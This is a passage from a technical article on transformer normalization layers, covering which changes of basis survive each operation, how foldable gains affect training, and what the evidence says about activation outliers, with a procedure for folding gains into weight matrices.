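Replacing the length with a constant does no harm to the symmetry, because a rotation leaves lengths alone. Dropping the terms with $i \neq j$ does. For $(2, 0)$ and for its rotated version $(1.414, 1.414)$, the bracket is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \quad\text{and}\quad \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & -0.5 \\ -0.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

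The first matrix is diagonal, so the approximation leaves it unchanged, but it removes half of the second matrix's entries. The approximation therefore treats a vector on an axis differently from the same vector rotated to lie between axes.

Leaving out these terms can make a network easier to analyze. *SCALAR* (2025), a study of how features in small language models interact, replaced LayerNorm with DyT because DyT is pointwise, which made the derivatives of the whole feed-forward block practical to compute.

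Stollenwerk also found a closer pointwise match to RMSNorm. The divisor for coordinate $i$ contains $x_i^2$ plus the squares of all the other coordinates, and replacing that second part with a constant $b$ gives

$$y_i = \sqrt d\,\frac{x_i}{\sqrt{b + x_i^2}}.$$

In a simulation, Stollenwerk enlarged one coordinate of a random vector step by step and fitted tanh and a new function, DyISRU, to the coordinate's normalized values. The average error was 0.33 for tanh and below 0.01 for DyISRU. DyISRU is still pointwise and nonlinear, so it fixes the coordinate axes as firmly as tanh does. It is also odd, so it preserves sign-flip symmetry.

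### Later replacements for normalization

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers*, searched through many pointwise functions and settled on

$$\mathrm{Derf}(x) = \gamma\odot\mathrm{erf}(\alpha x + s) + \beta,$$

where erf is an S-shaped curve related to the Gaussian distribution and $s$ is one learned number per layer. On ImageNet, an image transformer classified 82.8 percent of images correctly with Derf, 82.5 percent with DyT and 82.3 percent with LayerNorm. The function behind DyISRU also reached 82.3 percent, so resembling RMSNorm more closely did not help. In GPT-2, Derf matched LayerNorm's loss of 2.94, and DyT reached 2.97.

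Before the search, Chen and colleagues also tested the linear function $f(x) = x$, which favours no axes, but training with it failed. They explain that functions which grow too fast do not limit the variance of the activations. Since every curved pointwise function fixes the axes, a designer who replaces normalization with a pointwise function that trains successfully should expect to lose the stream's rotation symmetry.

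The shift $s$ can be folded into the stream, which restores the sign flips. A nonzero $s$ prevents them because $\mathrm{erf}(-z + s)$ is not a fixed multiple of $\mathrm{erf}(z + s)$. But $\alpha x + s = \alpha(x + s/\alpha)$, so adding $s/\alpha$ to every coordinate of the stream has the same effect as the shift. If $s/\alpha$ is 0.4 in one layer and 0.6 in the next, the embedding adds 0.4 and the output bias of the sublayer in between adds the remaining 0.2. With $s$ gone from every layer, the function is odd again and any coordinate's sign can flip. A model without output biases would need to add them first.

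A layer can replace the normalization formula without singling out the coordinate axes. Liu, Ullah and Kumar (2026), in *LENS*, write LayerNorm, RMSNorm, DyT and Derf in the common form $a(x)\odot x + b(x)$. Within this form, RMSNorm's multiplier is the same for every coordinate apart from the gain, whereas DyT's multiplier for coordinate $i$ is $\tanh(\alpha x_i)/x_i$, which depends on that coordinate's own value.

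The replacement, LENSNorm, uses a small network to compute two numbers per token, then multiplies the whole vector by the first and adds the second to every coordinate. The dense matrix at the start of the small network can undo any invertible change of basis, and so can the matrices applied to LENSNorm's output. Adding the second number shifts the vector along the all-ones direction, so the only restriction is that the change of basis must map that direction to itself. LENSNorm therefore allows many changes of basis that RMSNorm does not.

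On a small image classification task, LENSNorm reached 80.2 percent accuracy and LayerNorm 80.3 percent. A variant with separate numbers for each coordinate, which acts as a gate on the stream and fixes its axes, improved accuracy by only 0.2 to 0.8 percentage points.

### Softmax across coordinates

Softmax turns a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1:

$$\mathrm{softmax}(z)_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

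Each softmax output depends on every input, so softmax is not pointwise and the theorem for pointwise functions does not cover it. Its effect still depends on the choice of axes. It maps $(2, 0)$ to $(0.881, 0.119)$ and $(4, 0)$ to $(0.982, 0.018)$. If we first rotate both inputs by 45 degrees, each has two equal coordinates and softmax maps both to $(0.5, 0.5)$, so no later matrix can map them to different outputs.

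To find what survives, suppose that a matrix $A$ before softmax has the same effect as some matrix $B$ after it. With three coordinates, the possible outputs fill a triangle whose corners are $(1,0,0)$, $(0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1)$. $B$ has to map this triangle onto itself, so it sends corners to corners and can only reorder the coordinates. The same reasoning works for any number of coordinates. Two inputs have the same softmax only if they differ by a constant added to every coordinate, which leaves

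$$A = P + \mathbf{1}v^\top,$$

where $P$ reorders the coordinates and $v$ is any vector that keeps $A$ invertible. The second term adds the single number $v^\top z$ to every coordinate, and softmax ignores it.

*Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* puts softmax in the same class as tanh, GELU and sigmoid, and lists that class as allowing only permutations. This is slightly too strict for tanh, which also allows sign flips, and for softmax, which also allows adding the same constant to every input.

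At the end of a language model, softmax acts on one score per token in the vocabulary. This makes the token coordinates special, but not the coordinates of the residual stream, because the unembedding matrix can undo any rotation of the stream. Zhao and colleagues note that adding the same vector to every row of a weight matrix before softmax has no effect, so the average row of the unembedding matrix does not affect the predicted probabilities.

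Softmax can also act on the hidden units of a feed-forward layer. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) proposed such an activation function, SoLU, in *Softmax Linear Units*:

$$\mathrm{SoLU}(x) = x\odot\mathrm{softmax}(x).$$

SoLU multiplies each coordinate of $x$ by its softmax weight, so large units suppress small ones. Adding the same constant to every coordinate changes the output, because $x$ also appears outside the softmax. For instance, $(2, 0)$ gives $(1.76, 0)$, while $(3, 1)$ gives $(2.64, 0.12)$. The only remaining symmetry is permutation, since reordering the inputs reorders the outputs in the same way. In blinded tests, SoLU substantially increased the fraction of hidden units that people could interpret, with little or no loss in performance.

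The improvement from SoLU probably came from competition between units changing which features they learned. It cannot have come from a stricter choice of axes, because GELU, which SoLU replaced, also allows only reorderings.

### Softmax across tokens and heads

In ordinary attention, softmax acts on a row of scores, one for each token that the current token can attend to. The tokens compete for weight, and each token's value vector is multiplied by its weight. Because this weight is a single number, it scales all channels of the value vector alike, so attention's softmax favours no channel. It does single out the individual tokens, so a mixture of two tokens would not behave like a token.

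*Softmax Linear Attention* (2026) instead applies a softmax across heads, so that they compete. The softmax gives each head one number, which makes the heads a preferred basis but again leaves the basis for the channels within each head arbitrary.

The LENS paper also replaces attention's softmax with small learned networks. One of them applies a dense matrix to the whole row of scores, with separate weights for each position. Unlike with softmax, reordering the scores therefore changes the output values as well as their order. Like softmax, the network produces one number per token, so it treats all channels the same.

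### Expert routing

A mixture-of-experts layer has to choose which of its feed-forward units, called experts, to run for each token. *Efficient Quantization of Mixture-of-Experts with Theoretical Generalization Guarantees* (2026) describes a common form of this choice, or routing. The router has one learned vector $r_e$ for each expert and computes the scores $r_e^\top x$. It keeps the experts with the highest scores, applies softmax to those scores and gives every other expert a weight of zero. The layer's output is the weighted sum

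$$y = \sum_{e\,\in\,\text{selected}} p_e\,E_e(x),$$

where $E_e$ is an expert and $p_e$ its weight.

Selecting the top scores is an abrupt nonlinearity, but a dense matrix separates it from the stream. If the stream rotates by $Q$, the router's vectors can rotate with it, and

$$(Qr_e)^\top Qx = r_e^\top x.$$

The scores stay the same, so the selection and the weights do too. *CodeQuant* (Yin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses this to compress mixture-of-experts models. The router and all the experts share one rotation, which adds no computation when the model runs.

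The rotation is exact, but rounding the weights afterwards can change which expert the router selects when two experts have close scores. Yin and colleagues therefore also penalise changes in the router's scores when they adjust the compressed weights.

Every matrix that the normalization feeds must absorb the preceding gain, including the router, as Jokar notes in *Transforms for LLM Quantization* (2026). With 128 gated experts, this means 256 expert matrices and the router. Suppose the normalized vector is $(0.849, 1.131)$, the gain is $(2, 0.5)$, and the router vectors of two experts are $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$. With the gain, the scores are 1.697 and 0.566, so the token goes to the first expert. If an engineer folds the gain into the experts but not into the router, the scores are 0.849 and 1.131, and the token wrongly goes to the second expert.

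Routing thus singles out the coordinates that correspond to individual experts. Reordering the experts along with their router vectors leaves the layer's output unchanged. So does adding the same vector to every $r_e$, which shifts all scores equally, unless the router passes each score through a sigmoid. But mixing the scores of two experts changes which one scores higher.

Inside each expert, the nonlinearity fixes the axes of the hidden units, as it does in an ordinary feed-forward layer. *DartQuant* (2025), another method for low-precision models, therefore has to rotate these units at runtime, as QuaRot does. The units within each expert can be reordered independently of those in other experts, but they cannot move between experts, because the router may activate one expert and not the other.

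Yin and colleagues reorder hidden units to make the weights easier to compress. They describe how to reorder the up and down matrices, but in a gated expert the gate matrix needs the same reordering.

An expert with no nonlinearity would allow any invertible change of basis among its hidden units, so routing would distinguish the experts from one another but not the hidden axes within each expert. If each such expert had only one hidden unit, routing alone would fix the hidden axes, because distinguishing the experts would also distinguish the hidden units.

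### Normalization within groups

Some layers split a vector into groups of coordinates and normalize each group separately. *Privacy from Symmetry* (2026) confirms that RMSNorm commutes with every rotation if its gain is a single number. Applying this form of RMSNorm to each group separately therefore commutes with every rotation within a group.

Grouped normalization does not generally commute with changes of basis that mix coordinates from different groups, even if they only reorder coordinates. For example, with two coordinates per group, the groups in $(3, 4, 6, 8)$ have root mean squares of 3.54 and 7.07, so the vector normalizes to $(0.85, 1.13, 0.85, 1.13)$. Swapping the first and third coordinates before normalizing and swapping them back afterward gives $(0.50, 0.78, 1.18, 1.32)$ instead. Activation functions that treat all coordinates alike do commute with this swap, but not with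 all the rotations within groups that grouped normalization commutes with.

Because each group's outputs lie on a separate sphere, the only allowed changes are rotating each sphere, exchanging whole groups of equal size, and rescaling each group before it is normalized. A vector of 4,096 coordinates split into 32 groups of 128 has 260,096 rotation parameters, about 3 percent of the number without groups.

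Grouped RMSNorm with a single group is ordinary RMSNorm. With one coordinate per group, it divides each coordinate by its absolute value, leaving only the sign, so it acts as a pointwise nonlinearity.

Whether grouping affects the stream again depends on where it acts. Like query and key gains, normalizing each head's queries, keys or outputs restricts only the space inside the attention unit. But group normalization in an image network can act directly on the stream's channels. It also subtracts each group's mean, so the rotations must preserve each group's all-ones direction. Computing its statistics over all pixels adds no restriction, because rotating the channels preserves the length of the vector at each pixel.

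Instance normalization, another method from image networks, computes a mean and standard deviation for each channel across the pixels of one image. Zhu and colleagues note that it differs from the other normalization methods only in what it averages over. Because each channel's divisor varies with the image, instance normalization cannot be folded after training, unlike batch normalization. It acts like a gate on every coordinate, and only reorderings and nonzero scales pass through it.

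### Which space each operation affects

The table leaves out gains and biases that the next matrix can absorb.

| Operation | Space affected | Surviving changes of basis |
|---|---|---|
| RMSNorm | Residual stream | Rotations and an overall scale |
| Dynamic Tanh | Residual stream | Reorderings, sign flips and an overall scale |
| Derf | Residual stream | As for Dynamic Tanh, if output biases can absorb the shift |
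| LENSNorm | Residual stream | Invertible maps that keep the all-ones direction |
| Attention softmax | List of tokens, no channels | Reorderings, and a constant added to every score |
| Final softmax | Vocabulary | Reorderings, and a constant added to every score |
| SoLU | Hidden units of a feed-forward layer | Reorderings |
| Top-k routing with softmax | List of experts | Reorderings, and a constant added to every score |
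| SwiGLU inside an expert | That expert's hidden units | Reorderings, and nonzero scales on the up branch |
| RMSNorm within groups | The vector it normalizes, such as a head's output | Rotations and a scale inside each group, and exchanges of equal-sized groups |
| Instance normalization | Image channels | Reorderings and nonzero scales |

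## How foldable gains still affect training

During training, a foldable gain and the matrix it can later be folded into are separate parameters, and the optimizer updates both. Gradients depend on how a network's function is parameterized, so two networks that compute the same function can take different steps on the same data. This can affect accuracy. LayerScale's scales are foldable, yet they made deep image networks more accurate.

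### One step of gradient descent

Take a pre-norm gain $g$ and the matrix $W$ that reads its output. (If several matrices read the same vector, stack them into one.) The network's function depends only on the folded matrix $V = W\,\mathrm{diag}(g)$, whose column $j$ is $v_j = g_jw_j$. Let $G_j$ be the gradient of the loss $L$ with respect to $v_j$, and $\eta$ the learning rate. If the network stored $V$ directly, one step would change column $j$ by $-\eta G_j$. With the gain stored separately, the chain rule gives

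$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_j} = g_jG_j, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial g_j} = w_j^\top G_j.$$

Updating both and multiplying them together changes the column by

$$\Delta v_j = -\eta\left(g_j^2\,G_j + (w_j^\top G_j)\,w_j\right) + \eta^2 g_j(w_j^\top G_j)\,G_j.$$

The last term is negligible when $\eta$ is small. The gain appears squared because it scales both the gradient that reaches $W$ and the resulting change in $W$. The term along $w_j$ comes from the gain's own update, which can only lengthen or shorten the column.

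Adam changes this arithmetic because it divides each parameter's step by a running measure of the size of that parameter's gradient. Ji, Sabanayagam and colleagues (2026), in *The Quantization Benefits of Residual-Free Transformers*, use sign descent as a simplified model of Adam. Every parameter then moves by exactly $\eta$, and the column changes by

$$-\eta\left(|g_j|\,\mathrm{sign}(G_j) + \mathrm{sign}(w_j^\top G_j)\,w_j\right).$$

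For example, let $v_j = (2, 0)$ and $G_j = (1, 1)$. The table gives the change in $v_j$ as a multiple of $-\eta$, leaving out the $\eta^2$ term.

| How the network stores $(2, 0)$ | Gradient descent | Sign descent |
|---|---|---|
| As one column | $(1, 1)$ | $(1, 1)$ |
| Gain 2, column $(1, 0)$ | $(5, 4)$ | $(3, 2)$ |
| Gain 1, column $(2, 0)$ | $(5, 1)$ | $(3, 1)$ |

All three networks compute the same function before the step, but different functions after it.

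The gain also makes training depend on the axes of the residual stream. If the network stores $V$ directly, rotating the stream by $Q$ turns $V$ into $VQ^\top$ and $G$ into $GQ^\top$, so the gradient step rotates with them. With separate gains, the term along $w_j$ is computed from matching columns of $W$ and $G$, and a rotation mixes those columns. This dependence is present from the first step, even if every gain starts at 1.

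Replacing the gain vector with a single number $\gamma$ avoids this. The step on $V = \gamma W$ is then proportional to $\gamma^2G + \mathrm{tr}(W^\top G)\,W$, and the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) does not change when the stream rotates.

### A quantity that gradient flow conserves

Gradient flow is the limit of gradient descent as the steps become infinitely small. The two derivatives above then give

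$$\frac{d}{dt}\,g_j^2 = \frac{d}{dt}\,\lVert w_j\rVert^2 = -2\,g_j\,w_j^\top G_j,$$

so $g_j^2 - \lVert w_j\rVert^2$ stays constant throughout training. The squared gain and the squared length of its column rise and fall by the same amount.

Suppose the size of the gain $g_j$ and the length of $w_j$ start out equal. Their product is the length of $v_j$, so $g_j^2 = \lVert v_j\rVert$. For gradients at right angles to the columns, a column of $V$ with length 4 has its gradient multiplied by 4, and one with length 0.25 has it multiplied by 0.25, so equal gradients move the longer column 16 times as far. The columns for coordinates that the sublayer already weights heavily therefore change faster, which would not happen if the network stored $V$ as one matrix.

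The effect depends on the starting values. If the gain starts much larger than the length of its column, $g_j^2$ hardly changes while the column stays short, and training resembles gradient descent on $V$ with a different learning rate.

Gradient descent with finite steps follows this law only approximately, since each step changes the conserved quantity by $\eta^2\left((w_j^\top G_j)^2 - g_j^2\lVert G_j\rVert^2\right)$. Adam does not conserve it even in the limit of small steps, because it rescales the gradients of the gain and the matrix separately.

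### Weight decay becomes a group lasso

Applied to both factors, weight decay adds the penalty

$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\left(g_j^2 + \lVert w_j\rVert^2\right) \;\ge\; \lambda\,|g_j|\,\lVert w_j\rVert = \lambda\lVert v_j\rVert$$

for each column, with equality when $|g_j| = \lVert w_j\rVert$. The network can trade scale between the two factors without changing its function, so at a minimum of the penalized loss they are equal and the total penalty is $\lambda\sum_j\lVert v_j\rVert$. Statisticians call this a group lasso. Unlike a sum of squares, it tends to set whole columns to zero.

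*Deep Learning Meets Sparse Regularization* (2023) derives the same penalty for neurons whose incoming weights can be multiplied by a positive constant, and outgoing weights divided by it, without changing the network's output. *Explicit Regularization in Overparametrized Models via Noise Injection* (2022) studies a number multiplied by a vector, the form a gain takes, and finds that adding random noise to both factors also produces a kind of group lasso.

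With weight decay, $g_j^2 - \lVert w_j\rVert^2$ is also no longer conserved. Under gradient flow with decay on both factors, it shrinks in proportion to $e^{-2\lambda t}$, so the factors approach balance from any starting point.

The group lasso is not rotation-invariant. If $V$ has a single row, $(5, 0)$, rotating the stream by the earlier matrix $Q$ turns that row into $(3, 4)$. The sum of squares is 25 in both cases, but the sum of column lengths rises from 5 to 7. Decay on both factors therefore favours solutions in which a sublayer reads few coordinates, while decay on $V$ alone does not.

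Duersch and colleagues analysed a stronger version of this penalty for a compression method called GaugeLasso. They penalize the lengths of the two factors without squaring them. With equal weights, the penalty is $\lambda(|g_j| + \lVert w_j\rVert)$, and its minimum for a given $v_j$ is $2\lambda\sqrt{\lVert v_j\rVert}$.

| Penalty, with $\lambda = 1$ | $V = (5, 0)$ | $V = (3, 4)$ |
|---|---|---|
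| Weight decay on $V$ | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| Weight decay on gain and matrix | 5 | 7 |
| Unsquared lengths of gain and matrix | 4.47 | 7.46 |

They also explain why one should not penalize the product $|g_j|\,\lVert w_j\rVert$. The penalty's gradient with respect to each factor is proportional to the size of the other, so the smaller factor shrinks faster. For example, suppose the gain is 2 and the column's length is 1. A product penalty depends only on $V$, so under gradient flow it keeps $g_j^2 - \lVert w_j\rVert^2$ at 3. When the column reaches zero, the gain is still $\sqrt3$, and the penalty no longer shrinks it. Separate penalties keep shrinking both factors, so the method can remove the coordinate completely.

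In a character-level language model, GaugeLasso reduced the computation per token about sevenfold. The compressed model reached a perplexity of 2.61, compared with 2.65 for an ordinary model using the same amount of computation. Pruning a fully trained model by the same measure gave 3.19. The penalty therefore changed what the network learned, as well as identifying what could be removed.

Ordinary weight decay probably has a much weaker effect. *PathProx* (2022) notes that gradient descent with weight decay rarely reaches the sparse solutions that theory predicts. Many training recipes also exempt gains from decay, so training can avoid any penalty on $V$ by shrinking $W$ and enlarging the gain. AdamW, the usual version of Adam, applies decay separately from its rescaled gradient step, so training need not settle at a minimum of the penalized loss.

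### Outliers without per-coordinate gains

The derivation shows that gains can make training favour the axes, but not that they cause the outlier dimensions found in real models. Elhage and colleagues tested whether they do by replacing the normalization in their 200-million-parameter model with one with a single learned scale. The model performed just as well and its activations were at least as heavy-tailed as before, so per-coordinate gains were not needed to produce its outliers.

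Rotating the trained model barely changed its loss. Elhage and colleagues then trained models with fixed random rotations wherever a sublayer read from or wrote to the stream. In one model, where every sublayer used the same rotation, the stream's kurtosis was almost exactly 3. But when they undid the rotation, they found that the vectors the sublayers worked on still had heavy tails.

This is expected from the algebra, because the model is an ordinary transformer with its stream written in different coordinates. The outliers line up with the axes in which the network stores its weights, which are also the axes Adam uses. The experiment is evidence against rounding error in the stream as the cause, since the stream had no outliers.

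A second model used a different random rotation at every read and write. The stream again had a kurtosis of about 3, but this time the vectors entering the feed-forward units had only small tails, mostly in early layers. The model's loss soon matched that of the ordinary model. Outliers of the usual size therefore seem to form only when many layers share the same axes, which isn't necessary for good performance.

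Elhage and colleagues suspected that Adam caused outliers but did not train a model without it. A later comparison used a 12-million-parameter transformer that learned to write simple children's stories, trained either with Adam or with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with momentum. Its excess kurtosis rose above 100 with Adam but stayed near 0 with SGD, though SGD needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss. Adam was necessary for outliers in this small model, but the comparison does not show that Adam is sufficient to cause them, or that SGD would prevent them in a large model.

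### Adam needs help from normalization

He et al. compared normalizations in language models of about 130 million parameters, trained with AdamW. Large outliers appeared with LayerNorm, RMSNorm, and RMSNorm without learned parameters. The version without parameters had the highest kurtosis, so here too, removing the gains did not reduce the outliers.

They then switched the optimizer to SOAP, which rotates each weight matrix's gradient into axes computed from earlier gradients, applies Adam's rescaling there, and rotates the result back. This greatly reduced the outliers in a pre-norm model without gains. The outliers therefore depend on the axes in which Adam rescales the steps, not just on the rescaling itself.

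A second set of models, with 125 million parameters and LayerNorm, shows how large the effect can be. At the same learning rate, changing from AdamW to SOAP lowered the average kurtosis from 61.4 to 5.1 and the perplexity from 15.40 to 14.80. After rounding weights and activations to 8 bits, the perplexity was 59.0 with AdamW and 16.4 with SOAP. (He and colleagues' kurtosis is 1 when all coordinates are equally active, so these figures are not excess kurtosis.)

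But Adam alone does not produce large outliers either. He et al. designed a transformer block without the usual normalization layers. It multiplies each sublayer's output by a small constant and controls attention scores separately, usually by normalizing queries and keys. In a 7-billion-parameter model built from these blocks and trained with AdamW, kurtosis stayed below 10, while in an ordinary pre-norm model it exceeded 600. Both models reached about the same loss over 6 billion training tokens. He et al. conclude that extreme outliers come from an interaction between pre-norm layers and optimizers that rescale each weight separately.

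The residual connection helps preserve outliers once they form, as Ji and colleagues show with a simplified calculation that assumes independent coordinates. Multiplying a vector by a dense orthogonal matrix averages over all its coordinates and divides excess kurtosis by roughly the width, or by 1,000 for 1,000 coordinates and matrix entries of equal size. Adding an independent Gaussian vector of the same variance, as a sublayer might, divides excess kurtosis by only 4 because the original coordinates are still there.

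### The Outlier-Safe Pre-Training ablation

One study did find a large effect of gains. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, trained 1.4-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens and varied three things:

- **The optimizer.** Muon replaces Adam for the weight matrices. It takes the accumulated gradient of a whole matrix and sets all its singular values to 1, so $A\Sigma B^\top$ becomes $AB^\top$. If the stream rotates, this step rotates with it. Park and colleagues kept Adam for the embeddings in most runs, because Muon would have slowed training by a further 6 percent.
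- **The normalization.** A single learned scale replaces the gain vector. Park and colleagues found that a small fixed scale slowed early training and a fixed scale of 1 made later training unstable.
- **An embedding projection.** An extra dense matrix follows the embedding, and another comes before the unembedding. Both can be folded away after training.

The model card from dmis-lab, the group behind the study, lists which changes each model used. Only the models in the last two rows below use the single-scale norm. The axis-dependence column is inferred from the algebra.

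| Optimizer | Single-scale norm | Embedding projection | What still depends on the stream's axes | Excess kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | No | No | Adam on all weights, gains | 1818.56 |
| Muon, Adam for embeddings | No | No | Adam on embeddings, gains | 1575.12 |
| Muon, Adam for embeddings | No | Yes | Gains | 703.23 |
| Muon only | No | No | Gains | 361.35 |
| Muon, Adam for embeddings | Yes | No | Adam on embeddings | 66.69 |
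| Muon, Adam for embeddings | Yes | Yes | Nothing | 0.04 |

The last row shows the result expected from symmetry. If the starting weights have no preferred direction and neither the architecture nor the optimizer depends on the axes, every rotation of the trained stream is equally likely. Its coordinates should then look like those of a randomly rotated vector, with an excess kurtosis near 0. The embedding projection contributes to this because Adam then works along the axes of the embedding table, and a dense matrix trained by Muon sits between the table and the stream.

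Changing only the normalization lowered excess kurtosis from 703.23 to 0.04 in models with the embedding projection, and from 1575.12 to 66.69 in models without it. The first comparison is the clearest evidence that foldable gains can affect training, since either kind of scale can be folded away after training in a pre-norm model.

Gains may matter only once the optimizer no longer favours the axes, which would explain why removing them made no difference for Elhage and colleagues or for He and colleagues. On this reading, the outliers survive without gains under Adam because they have another cause, whereas under Muon gains are the main remaining cause, so removing them removes most of the outliers.

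This interpretation fits every result above, but no single study has tested it. The ablation didn't include a model that combines Adam with the single-scale norm. If that model also had an excess kurtosis above 1,000, the interpretation would be much better supported. A low excess kurtosis would mean that gains matter under Adam too, at least at this size. The evidence that gains don't matter under Adam comes from smaller models and different measurements.

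Kurtosis differs by a factor of two between the third and fourth rows, even though the algebra implies that gains are the only remaining source of axis dependence in both. He et al. found that kurtosis can rise and fall during training, so a single measurement at the end may not rank similar models reliably. The difference between 703 and 0.04 is too large for this to matter.

Removing the outliers hardly reduced accuracy. At full precision, the first and last models averaged 41.5 and 41.4 percent on ten benchmarks, with perplexities of 11.4 and 11.2. With weights, activations, and stored keys and values rounded to 4 bits, perplexity was about 80,000 for the first model and 19.6 for the last. Park and colleagues then trained the full design on a trillion tokens, and outliers still did not appear.

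The normalization and the optimizer can affect each other's performance, in addition to affecting outliers. *Does Your Optimizer Care How You Normalize?* (2026) paired Muon with Derf, the pointwise replacement for normalization described in the previous section. Muon made the weights grow faster than AdamW did, which pushed 83 percent of Derf's inputs into the flat parts of its curve, compared with 10 percent under AdamW. With Muon, Derf's loss was 0.97 nats higher than RMSNorm's. Reducing Derf's starting scale from 0.5 to 0.3 closed about 80 percent of this gap but slightly increased the loss under AdamW. Testing a normalization with only one optimizer can therefore be misleading.

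### Outliers that rescale the other coordinates

In *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, Qiu and colleagues argue that outliers have a useful function. They call a coordinate that is large for nearly every token a residual sink, by analogy with the attention sinks described earlier, and found such coordinates in Qwen3, Qwen3-Next, GPT-OSS and DeepSeek-V3. GPT-OSS has residual sinks even though its learned attention sink has removed the usual concentration of attention on the first token.

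In one of their own models, coordinate 304 was far larger than the others across tokens. Most gains were close to 1, but the gain for coordinate 304 differed from 1 in every layer and was as low as 0.004. The model thus built up a very large value and then nearly removed it before it reached any weight matrix.

Such a value still shrinks the other coordinates through RMSNorm's shared divisor. Let $r$ be the size of the outlier as a fraction of the vector's length, and let its gain be at most $\epsilon$ times the largest gain. Qiu and colleagues show that the root mean square of the output is at most

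$$\max_i|g_i|\,\sqrt{(1-r^2) + \epsilon^2r^2}.$$

With a largest gain of 1 and $\epsilon = 0.004$, this limit is 0.44 when $r = 0.9$ and 0.14 when $r = 0.99$. The network can therefore scale the rest of the vector up or down by adjusting one coordinate.

To test whether training relies on this, they trained 2-billion-parameter models on 120 billion tokens, limiting or replacing the outliers in different ways. Only some runs used gated attention, which reduces attention sinks.

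| Change to the model | Gated attention | Largest activation | Final loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 6,000 | 1.964 |
| Clip the stream at 1,000 | No | 1,000 | 1.970 |
| Clip the stream at 100 | No | Diverged | Diverged |
| Dynamic Tanh for RMSNorm | No | 73 | 2.216 |
| None | Yes | 2,800 | 1.957 |
| Clip the stream at 10 | Yes | 10 | 1.960 |
| Dynamic Tanh for RMSNorm | Yes | 32 | 2.041 |
| Dynamic Tanh with a gate | Yes | 53 | 1.969 |
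| PreAffine | Yes | 640 | 1.954 |
| GatedNorm | Yes | 430 | 1.951 |

The methods that only prevented large values made the loss worse. PreAffine, which applies a gain before the division, and GatedNorm, which applies a gate after it, give the network other ways to rescale the vector. Both reduced the outliers and slightly improved the loss. With GatedNorm, the most extreme gain was 0.73, so the gains no longer erased any coordinate after normalization.

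PreAffine makes the values in the stream smaller, but its gain enlarges some of them again just before the division, so the outliers are partly moved rather than removed. In a model of about 24 billion parameters, the largest activation fell from 1,960 to 988. Large activations still appeared during the first tenth of training, then faded. Qiu and colleagues suggest that the gain took time to grow large enough to replace them. GatedNorm showed no such early surge.

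The larger models also show that a model with a smaller outlier in the stream is not necessarily easier to compress. The table gives average benchmark scores for the 24-billion-parameter models, all of which use gated attention.

| Normalization | Full precision | 4-bit weights and activations |
|---|---|---|
| RMSNorm | 52.71 | 51.23 |
| PreAffine | 52.99 | 50.23 |
| GatedNorm | 54.79 | 53.56 |

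The 4-bit scores include the effect of SmoothQuant, which moves scale from activations into weights before rounding. PreAffine lost the most from rounding, even though its stream had smaller outliers than the RMSNorm model's.

### A function or an artefact?

Qiu and colleagues' title overstates the role of outlier-driven rescaling by calling it "essential" for training transformers. Park and colleagues removed the outliers without raising perplexity, and He and colleagues matched a pre-norm model's loss without the usual normalization. The clipping results are also hard to interpret, because clipping adds a new nonlinearity to the stream. With gated attention, clipping at 10 raised the loss by only 0.003. Without gated attention, Dynamic Tanh needed a low learning rate, which may account for some of its higher loss.

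The evidence does support the weaker claim that standard transformers use large activations to rescale the residual stream, and rely on them less when they have another way to do it. The best evidence is the version of GatedNorm with a single gate value, which can rescale the stream without favouring any axis. It reduced residual sinks about as much as the version with a separate gate for each coordinate, though its loss was close to the baseline's.

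RMSNorm's divisor depends only on the vector's length, so a large component in any direction would rescale the rest equally well. The need to rescale can therefore explain why a large component exists, but not why it lies on a single coordinate. The optimizer, Adam, can explain this alignment because its steps depend on the choice of axes.

Gains offer a second explanation for the alignment. A component that only changes the divisor should have little effect on what the sublayer reads. If the component lies on one coordinate, a small gain suppresses it for every matrix that reads the vector, whereas for any other direction, training has to make each row of those matrices nearly orthogonal to it separately. A small gain also helps keep the component suppressed, because it scales down the effect of later changes to that column of $W$. With a gain of 0.004, a given change in the column has 1/250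 of the effect it would have with a gain of 1.

This hypothesis would explain why Park and colleagues still saw outliers with Muon until they replaced the gain vectors. It also predicts that a model trained with Muon and a single-scale norm might still contain a large component, spread over many coordinates, that rescales the others. Kurtosis can't test this prediction. Instead, one could look for a direction in which nearly every token has a large value, remove that component just before the normalization, and measure how the output's size and the loss change. If no such direction exists, the outliers' rescaling role is a by-product of ordinary training, and networks don't need it.

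## What an analyst can fold and how to check it

Once training ends, gains are fixed numbers, and an analyst can choose where to store them. The choice matters when reading the weights. In the model whose coordinate 304 had a gain of 0.004, a weight of 10 on that coordinate has no more effect than a weight of 0.04 on a coordinate with a gain of 1.

### A procedure for an unfamiliar model

1. List every per-coordinate operation in the code that runs the model: gains, biases, gates, activation functions, scales on residual branches, and any normalization of queries, keys or sublayer outputs.
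2. Trace every path into and out of each operation as far as the next matrix, addition, division or nonlinearity.
3. Apply the test. The coefficients must not depend on the input, every path must reach a free linear map, and no division or nonlinearity may come first.
4. Fold whatever passes, at high precision, and set the old gains to 1 and the old biases to 0.
5. Run the original and the folded model on real text and compare their outputs.
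6. Rotate the residual stream of the folded model by a random orthogonal matrix, compensate in the weights, and compare again.

An analyst cannot reliably infer the paths from parameter names. In Hugging Face's code for Llama, `post_attention_layernorm` normalizes the input of the feed-forward unit, so its gain folds into the gate and up matrices. In OLMo 2, the layer with the same name normalizes the output of attention, and its gain does not fold.

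open-machine's *gemma-4-E2B-FlashNorm*, a folded copy of a small Google model, is a useful worked example. The gain before each attention unit went into the query, key and value matrices, except in layers that reuse keys and values from elsewhere, where only the query matrix needed it. The gain before each feed-forward unit went into the gate and up matrices. The gains on sublayer outputs stayed where they were because they lead straight into an addition, and the final gain stayed because the model shares its embedding matrix with the unembedding. Someone who only wants to read the weights can still fold that final gain into a separate copy of the matrix.

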